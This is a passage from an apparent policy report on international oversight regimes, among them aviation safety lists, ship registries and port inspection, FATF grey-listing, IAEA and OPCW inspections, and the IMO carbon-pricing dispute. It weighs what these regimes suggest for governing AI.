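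These penalties work because airlines want access to American and European passengers, so they most affect countries whose airlines want to fly abroad. They also leave the United States and the EU, two rich markets, to judge compliance through their own assessments, although both apply ICAO's standards. In a survey the Commission published with the June update, 75 per cent of Europeans trusted the EU to keep politics out of the list, but the survey did not cover people in affected countries such as Tanzania.

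### Flag states and the firms that certify for them

A shipowner can choose which government regulates a ship. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands charge fees to register ships whose owners have no other connection to the country. Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries. Trade unions call such registries flags of convenience. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. A registry that enforces the rules strictly may lose customers to a laxer one.

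Open registries have a clear incentive to be lax, though not all of them are. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, for example, have good inspection records in European ports. The incentive is much weaker in aviation, because ownership rules and landing rights have mostly kept international airlines tied to a home country.

Most flag states also lack the surveyors to examine ships that may not visit their home ports for years, so they authorise private classification societies to inspect the ships and issue safety certificates on their behalf. These societies grew out of the insurance market in eighteenth-century London, where underwriters wanted an independent opinion of a ship's condition. Societies such as Lloyd's Register and Norway's DNV now write technical rules for hulls and engines and employ surveyors in ports around the world. The flag state remains legally responsible for the certificates.

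The shipowner chooses and pays the society that certifies its ship, which creates a conflict of interest. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika*, which flew the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. The Italian society RINA had certified the ship. French courts convicted RINA, the oil company Total and others of causing pollution, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. Since 2015 an IMO code has required flag states to supervise the societies that act for them. Any plan for private firms to audit AI developers would need to address the same conflict.

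The IMO's audits of member states became compulsory in January 2016, about seventeen years after ICAO's. Auditors from other member states visit each country roughly every seven years and examine how it meets its duties as a flag, port and coastal state, including whether it supervises its classification societies. But the IMO gives no score comparable to ICAO's percentage. It circulates the lessons without naming the countries, and a full report becomes public only if the state agrees. Shippers and insurers therefore learn little from the audits about which flags to avoid.

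### Inspection in port

Port states inspect foreign ships, which puts a ship at a disadvantage if the state where it is registered enforces the rules poorly. The Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany in 1978 and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 fourteen European governments agreed in Paris to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships and share the results. There are now nine such regional agreements, and the US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

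An inspector who boards a foreign ship first checks its certificates. The inspector must generally accept valid certificates unless there are "clear grounds" to believe that the ship or its equipment does not match them. A rusted hatch or a crew that cannot launch a lifeboat gives such grounds, and the inspector may then examine the ship in detail. If the ship is unfit to sail, the port state can detain it until the owner has made repairs. Port states apply the same standards to ships from countries outside the treaties, so owners cannot avoid the standards by registering ships in those countries.

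In 2023 and 2024 the countries of the Paris agreement carried out roughly 17,000 inspections a year, and about 4 per cent ended in detention. Because inspectors choose ships partly by risk and see each one for only a few hours, the detention rate does not measure the share of the world's ships that are unsafe. The Paris countries inspect ships with the worst risk profile about every six months and those with the best every two to three years. The profile depends on the ship's record, age and type, and on its operator, classification society and flag.

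The Paris countries also rank flags on white, grey and black lists, according to detentions over three years. Panama dropped from the white list to the grey list in 2023. If a registry is careless, even its good ships are inspected more often, and their owners can move them to another registry. Some of the competition between registries therefore favours stricter ones, because a good record helps attract shipowners.

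Port state control works without the flag state's cooperation, because it needs only a port state willing to enforce the rules. But it applies only to ships that call at such ports, so it misses those that avoid them. Tankers carrying sanctioned oil routinely avoid strict ports, and some fly flags they have no right to fly.

### A list without a treaty

G7 leaders set up the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 by declaration rather than by treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it. The FATF has about forty members, including two regional organisations, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies modelled on it.

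Assessors, mostly officials from other governments, judge whether a country's laws and institutions match each of the FATF's forty recommendations. They then judge whether the system works, using eleven outcomes such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers and confiscate their profits. The FATF added this second assessment to its method in 2013, after a decade in which many countries had passed the required laws but enforced few of them.

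The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews countries that do poorly in its evaluations. In the round that began in 2014, a country came under review if it failed or only partly met at least twenty of the forty recommendations, or if it met other criteria for poor results in practice. It normally had a year to improve. If serious gaps remained, the FATF negotiated an action plan and put the country on its public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. The most serious cases go on the black list. The FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to business with these countries and, for North Korea and Iran, to take countermeasures such as limits on financial dealings. It added Myanmar to the black list in October 2022 but did not call for countermeasures against it.

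Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 items in two action plans. In 2020 its parliament passed a series of laws, and a court in Lahore convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States accuse Saeed of planning the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and Pakistan had arrested and released him several times before. It is hard to know what Pakistan would have done without the list, but the timing suggests that the list mattered.

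### How much do lists and treaties change?

Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) uses a statistical model to compare how long listed and unlisted states took to criminalise terrorist financing after the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began a new listing process in 2010. Listed states acted sooner, and the effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance. Morse argues that banks and investors treat the list as a warning about risk, so markets enforce compliance.

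This is good evidence that listing speeds up legislation, but weaker evidence about its effect on terrorist financing, because Morse measured legislation rather than prosecutions or blocked transfers. Listing is also not random, since the FATF lists the states with the largest gaps, which have the most legislation left to pass.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, examines capital flows to 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It uses a machine-learning method to choose which other influences on investment to control for. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was on the grey list. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 per cent of GDP or somewhat more.

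A loss of that size would be a severe shock for most economies, but there is reason to treat the estimate with caution. Countries often join the grey list when corruption or political trouble is already driving investors away, and no method can control for factors that the data do not record. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016), an earlier study of payments between banks, points to a smaller effect. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments, with no change in the number they sent. The two studies measured different things, since the earlier one counted payments of every kind, from family remittances to a company's purchase of a factory. Together they make some financial cost likely but leave its size uncertain.

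For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties in many fields and combined the results of the 82 of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, security and maritime affairs mostly did not. Of the design features the team examined, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to improve results in those fields.

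Supporters of a strong AI body can reasonably cite this finding against a treaty that contains only promises, but it does not prove that adding penalties would make any given treaty work. States tend to accept penalties where they already intend to comply, and trade treaties may succeed because each side can retaliate. The study also grouped treaties by field, so its result for maritime treaties does not show whether the safety rules in SOLAS work. It did not cover the FATF, because the FATF has no treaty.

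Critics object that most of the countries the FATF evaluates are not members and have no vote on its standards or lists, although their regional bodies can attend and speak. For years the grey list consisted largely of poorer countries, while London and New York handled far more dirty money. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on its own members, on high-income countries and on larger financial centres, and to give the least developed countries more time. Listing does more harm when banks drop customers in a listed country instead of checking them, which can cut off charities and migrants sending money home.

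The other complaint is that states pass laws to satisfy the assessors but do not enforce them. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies for clients, in over 180 countries, and asked for a company whose owner nobody could trace. The FATF's standards require such firms to identify the real owner. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure from lists, followed the rule far more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

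That result suggests that pressure changed behaviour in the havens as well as their laws, but also that the powerful states that wrote the standards were slower to apply them at home.

### When the trusted regulator is wrong

Aviation learned a harsher lesson about powerful states from the Boeing 737 MAX. The US FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and other countries relied heavily on its work when they let the aircraft into service. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, software that could push the nose down had acted on a false reading from a single sensor.

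The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, a long-standing practice that Congress had encouraged. A review panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with US prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

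China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and Indonesia followed within hours. The same day, the FAA told the world's airlines that the aircraft was airworthy. Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore banned it from their airspace on 12 March. Canada followed on the morning of 13 March, and the United States grounded it that afternoon.

Mutual recognition had spread one regulator's mistake around the world, but other states could still act because each controlled its own airspace. An ICAO-style audit would probably not have caught the fault, because it checks whether an authority has the staff and procedures to certify an aircraft, and the FAA had more of both than almost any other authority. Somebody would have had to examine the software itself to find the error. A body that certified national AI regulators would miss similar faults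 in the models if nobody outside the host state could test them.

The grounding also led other regulators to rely less on the FAA. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX in November 2020, but the European agency reviewed the design itself, added its own conditions, and let the aircraft return in January 2021. China did not approve the changes until December 2021, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

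## When have states let international inspectors in?

IAEA inspectors enter nuclear plants, measure the uranium and send samples to a laboratory near Vienna, whereas ICAO's auditors examine only the national aviation authority. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. The chemical industry is the only other civilian industry with a comparable international inspectorate.

Governments accepted international nuclear inspections in stages. The IAEA's founding Statute of 1957 tied safeguards to materials, equipment and services that came through the agency, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. A country that built its own reactor and fuelled it with its own uranium had no obligation to accept inspections. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, went much further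 by requiring every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards under Article III.1, which Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* quotes. The treaty does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China).

### Counting uranium and plutonium

Each state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the model text in the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, whether imported or produced domestically.

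The state first sets up a national system to measure and record its material. It sends the agency a report of everything it holds, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and describes the design of its plants. After that it reports changes in its stocks every month.

Operators keep separate accounts for each "material balance area", a zone where they can measure everything that goes in or out. From time to time they take a physical inventory and compare it with the books:

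material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plutonium store opens the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, its books show 110 kg. A count of 109.8 kg leaves 0.2 kg unaccounted for. Inspectors check the state's reports against the plant's records. They also take their own measurements and duplicate samples, because a dishonest operator could falsify both the books and the count.

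Small gaps are normal, since instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. To judge which gaps matter, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The table gives the figures from the agency's 2022 glossary and the time in which the agency has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the glossary figures. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share.

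| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if unused |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's paper argues that these quantities are about eight times too high for a competent weapon designer. They are not physical minimums, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. But both sides accept mass as the measure and disagree only about the threshold. A kilogram of plutonium is equally dangerous in every country and from one year to the next, and two inspectors who weigh it get the same answer. Nobody has yet found a similarly stable unit for what an AI model can do.

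Counting nuclear material works badly at very large plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent. Its books could be out by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without anybody cheating. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, radiation monitors and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the seal on a cask is intact and the camera shows nobody near it, they usually don't need to measure the contents again.

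### What the state keeps back, and what the Board can do

The 1972 text carefully limits inspectors' powers. On a routine visit they may see the records and go to "strategic points" agreed in advance. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week for most others, though it may make some visits unannounced. A state may turn down individual inspectors and send escorts with the rest. Inspection of a reactor may take up no more than a sixth of an inspector's working year. West Germany and Japan had pressed for limits of this kind because they feared that inspectors would pass industrial secrets to competitors.

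If routine visits leave questions unanswered, the agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere in the country, but it needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it. The Board may also report the state to the UN Security Council, without having to prove that anything is missing, if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

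The Board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 states whose nuclear technology is the most advanced in the world or in their region. The conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with seats for every region. The leading nuclear countries are therefore always present, but none has a veto, and a simple majority can find a state in non-compliance.

### Material that nobody declared

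This system tracked declared material well but was poor at finding anything else. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, where their colleagues had regularly visited declared reactors.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a second agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it also reports its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment, related research and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal enrichment years later.

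States may decline the protocol, and at the end of 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements. Without it, the agency can normally vouch only for the material a state has declared. The agency's fullest assurance is its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. According to a June 2026 EU statement to the Board (EU, 2026), the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63. The agency has carried out inspections for half a century, and the 75 states are about two fifths of those it covers.

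### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought a safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. The IAEA's samples from the Yongbyon complex pointed to several rounds of separation over a longer period, so the country probably had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 the agency requested special inspections of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

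The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under an October 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors were back at Yongbyon from 2007 to 2009, and the agency has since had to rely largely on satellite images.

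The inspectors' measurements revealed a false declaration within months, but the inspectors could do nothing with the result once the government refused further access. They remained in the country until 2002 only because of an American offer.

### Iran since 2025

Iran has stayed in the treaty, and its refusal of inspections is harder to judge because other states bombed its nuclear plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) describes what happened. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several locations. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.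 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board passed a new resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

Before the first attacks, the agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. This is the basis for the widely repeated statement that Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further. The agency can no longer say how large the stock is or where it is. It believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

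On 10 June 2026 the IAEA Board demanded full information and access from Iran, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions (AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026)). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Under the Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but it has wide discretion over timing (ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026)), and it had waited fifteen months before reporting Iran. A similar report in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions. Sanctions are unlikely this time, because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto action in the Council. Both also joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis (the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)).

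Speaking to the Board that day, Iran's ambassador argued that no country can give safe access to facilities under attack, and that the agency itself had pulled out for safety reasons (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). Under treaty law, he argued, a state is excused from a duty that has become impossible to perform. He also said the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material.

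Safety is a good reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites while the war goes on. It is a weaker reason at the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes left untouched, and it does not explain why Iran has failed to send a written report on its nuclear material, which requires no visit. The point about diversion does not address the test in the safeguards agreement, which is met if the agency cannot check whether material has been diverted.

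In November 2026 the agency proposed "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors, who had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. He also suggested that the request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Whatever his motives, inspectors' findings could be useful to an attacker, and states that expect this will be reluctant to let inspectors in.

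### The same agency and nuclear accidents

The IAEA has much less power over reactor safety. It publishes standards on the siting, design and operation of reactors, but these bind only its own operations and projects that it assists. National regulators license reactors and can shut them down. When a government invites it, the agency sends foreign experts to review a plant or the regulator, and the government decides what to do with their advice. Governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect in 1996. It requires members to report on their own safety and answer one another's questions at regular meetings, but it contains no penalties.

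An IAEA team that visited Japan in 2007 advised it to clarify the roles of its overlapping safety bodies. Japan created a single independent regulator only in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's head at the time, proposed reviewing one reactor in ten at random, but member states kept the reviews voluntary. In 2015 Switzerland sought a binding rule on upgrades to existing reactors. The United States and Russia were among the states that opposed it, and the members adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

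Governments admit inspectors to look for nuclear weapons but not to prevent reactor accidents, even though fallout can cross borders, as it did after Chernobyl. An unsafe reactor endangers the country's own people first, so other governments can partly rely on that country's self-interest. But a government that diverts plutonium does so on purpose, and its own regulator is unlikely to report it. By the same reasoning, states would accept foreign advice on AI accidents more readily than foreign inspectors, and the case for inspectors depends on how much governments suspect one another of hiding things.

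### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) polices a ban that applies to all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the great powers. Since 1997 its inspectors have watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023.

Preventing new production is harder because industry uses many of the ingredients. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for purposes such as research and protection. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics.

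Companies that produce chemicals above certain quantities declare this through their government, and the OPCW picks plants to visit. It normally gives 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and five days' for Schedule 3 plants. Before the pandemic it carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year. Inspectors check that a plant's activities match its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, but they do not try to account for every kilogram of chemicals in the country.

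The schedules also go out of date. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on them, and members added that family of agents only in 2019. The agent was still illegal, because the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, and the schedules only determine where inspectors look.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating may demand a "challenge inspection" at any place in that state's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Under "managed access" rules, the accused state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, switching off computers, restricting the analysis of samples to banned chemicals, and letting inspectors choose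 a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It may also keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land.

In 1984 the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention, when few expected the Soviet Union to agree. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials began to worry about their own secret military sites. Managed access, which British officials had tested at home, made the final text acceptable to both countries.

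No member of the OPCW has ever requested a challenge inspection. A state that did so would have to reveal some of its intelligence, inspectors might find nothing after a delay of several days, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples but did not demand entry to any Russian site. The procedure may still deter cheating, though nobody can show that it does.

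### Why governments agreed

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take over all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The two then negotiated the treaty's central terms between themselves and urged their allies to join. In the 1970s American pressure helped end nuclear weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan.

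For states without nuclear weapons, accepting inspections also brought access to nuclear technology. The IAEA has always had the task of spreading this technology as well as policing it. An agency document from the 1960s, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), justifies safeguards on the ground that peaceful nuclear technology is closely tied to making material for weapons. Since 1992 the main exporting countries have generally required comprehensive safeguards before they will sell a reactor or its fuel. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using advanced chips as a similar reward.

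Fear of a neighbour can lead a state to accept inspectors as readily as a reward can. Argentina and Brazil, which both had unsafeguarded enrichment programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's plants, and then let the IAEA in as well. In return for giving up some secrecy, each government learned what the other was doing.

The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT let the IAEA inspect only selected civilian facilities, under voluntary agreements that allow them to withdraw material from safeguards (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept inspection only of particular facilities and items. Even a state without nuclear weapons may take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor.

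The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States or China, the main host states for frontier AI, to accept inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it formally holds both countries to the same rules as all other parties. But in 1998 Congress passed an implementing law that allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

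## What happens when a powerful state refuses?

In April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee voted 63 to 16 to approve the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would have made shipowners pay for the greenhouse gases their ships emit. The United States then threatened to punish governments that supported it, and by December 2026 the committee was negotiating a weaker text.

Ships produce about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members unanimously set a target of net-zero emissions from international shipping by or around 2050, but did not decide how to reach it. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) describes the rules they later drafted. Every large ship would face two limits on the emissions from each unit of energy in its fuel. In 2028 the looser limit would be 4 per cent below the level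 of ordinary fuel and the stricter one 17 per cent below, and both would tighten each year. Owners would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser limit and $100 a tonne for those between the two.

Suppose a ship burns ordinary fuel in 2028 and emits 1,000 tonnes. The owner would owe $15,200 for the 40 tonnes above the looser limit and $13,000 for the 130 tonnes between the two limits. The total is $28,200, or about $28 per tonne emitted, unless the owner can buy cheaper credits from cleaner ships. The money would go into an IMO fund to reward clean ships and help poorer countries. Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the fund to raise $11–12 billion a year at first.

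The draft was already a compromise. More than 60 countries, led by Pacific islands, had wanted a levy on every tonne of emissions, while China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia preferred a system of tradable credits. The American delegation walked out midway through the April session. Saudi Arabia, which opposed the draft, called a vote, and the draft was approved with support from the EU, China, India and Brazil. About 25 states abstained, including Pacific islands that thought it too weak. BIMCO, the shipowners' association, judged in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that support had been "less than impressive" even then.

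### The American objection

In August 2025 four members of President Trump's cabinet, including Rubio and Lutnick, called the framework "a global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organization". Their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* argued that it would require expensive fuels that nobody could supply at scale, benefit China, and shut out liquefied natural gas, in which American companies lead. It also argued that shipowners would pass the fees on to consumers.

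The IMO's guide to the framework rejects the word "tax" because owners would pay only for emissions above a limit, and the money would go to a dedicated fund rather than national treasuries. Sending the money to a fund does little to answer the American complaint, because a charge that an international fund collects is arguably a greater intrusion on sovereignty than one that a parliament can repeal or whose revenue it can spend. But the charge would have applied to ships of every flag, and Americans would have paid only their share, through the price of freight.

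The United States could have opted out of the amendment by objecting after its adoption. But that would have exempted only ships under the American flag, and foreign ships carry nearly all of the country's seaborne trade. To keep the charge out of American freight bills, the government had to block the amendment for everyone.

The United States therefore put pressure on other governments. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that it was preparing tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies in case the framework passed (*U.S. Threatens Nations with Tariffs Over Support for IMO Net-Zero Shipping Deal*, 2025). The Dutch government confirmed that American representatives had warned it verbally.

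### How a majority postponed the vote

The committee met in London from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework as an amendment to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. On 15 October, American delegates asked it to abandon tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent, and to require written acceptance from two thirds of the parties. According to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, they called the usual procedure a way to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal". Most governments that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work".

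The committee never voted on the American request. On the Friday, Brazil called for a vote on the framework, and Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, a campaign group's account, says the IMO's lawyers advised confused delegates that a procedural motion takes precedence over a substantive one. The Saudi motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* counted 21 abstentions, including Greece and Cyprus, which broke with the rest of the EU. Russia, China and the big oil exporters voted for the delay.

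Tacit acceptance protects a technical agreement from neglect and from a few late objectors, but only once the committee has adopted it. The framework had not yet been adopted. Adoption required two thirds of the votes cast by parties to MARPOL's annex on air pollution, while adjourning the meeting required only a simple majority. States that were not parties to the annex could also vote on adjournment. The IMO counts 108 parties, but 127 states voted or abstained on the adjournment, so at least 19 of them could not have voted on the framework.

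But a better rule of procedure might not have saved the framework. If all 49 governments that wanted to continue had voted for adoption, 25 votes against would still have defeated it. Seas At Risk points out that some supporters of the adjournment did not oppose the framework, so nobody knows how the vote would have gone.

It is also hard to say how much the threats achieved. In India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, the UCL researchers took the number of states that had changed position since April as evidence that American pressure had worked. This is plausible for small exporters that depend on the American market. It is less convincing for China, which also switched from supporting the framework to supporting the delay, because China has resisted American tariffs on much larger matters. Some governments may have had second thoughts about the cost of fuel.

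### A weaker text in 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework altogether, as National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports. The committee did not do so at its spring session. The UCL Shipping and Oceans Research Group (2026), in *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, counted 59 states willing to use the framework as the basis for further work, including five that had voted for the adjournment. An alternative with no price on emissions, from Argentina and others, had 24 supporters.

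American officials described the same meeting as a "total collapse in support". In *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, a State Department statement, Pigott (2026) pointed out that Japan, Panama, Argentina and Liberia, which had all offered alternatives, represented more than 30 per cent of world tonnage. The UCL count is better evidence of how a vote might have gone, but tonnage also matters because objections from states with half of the world's fleet would stop the amendment even after adoption.

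The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, but on 30 November the regular committee took that day for its own business, so there was no adoption vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations had argued in a working group beforehand that MARPOL's air pollution annex does not cover mandatory payments. This turned a dispute about a charge into one about the IMO's mandate, although the IMO's legal division had earlier advised that the parties could use MARPOL for such payments if they chose.

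On 4 December the committee instead approved an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text would start with one limit instead of two and split it later, on a date still to be settled. Companies that fail to meet the limit could invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

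The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote. He said that a divided membership would find it harder to write the guidelines and set up the certification that the rules need (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Tom Pickerell feared that countries would trade away the substance of the deal to reach consensus (*Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, World Resources Institute, 2026). The outline partly supports Pickerell's concern, since it concedes a lot and the United States has not promised to accept the result.

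Shipowners still face some carbon charges even though the IMO was blocked. The EU's carbon market has covered shipping since 2024. It applies to all emissions on voyages between European ports and half of those on voyages to or from other regions, according to Libnanews' *Die IMO berichtet über die Entscheidung zu einem globalen Kohlenstoffpreis* (2026). Britain has similar rules. German shipowners complain that these rules burden them more than their competitors and wanted the global framework, according to dpa's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026).

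### Russia and flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The Netherlands, which lost far more citizens than any other country, and Australia brought a case against Russia to the ICAO Council in March 2022. They relied on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

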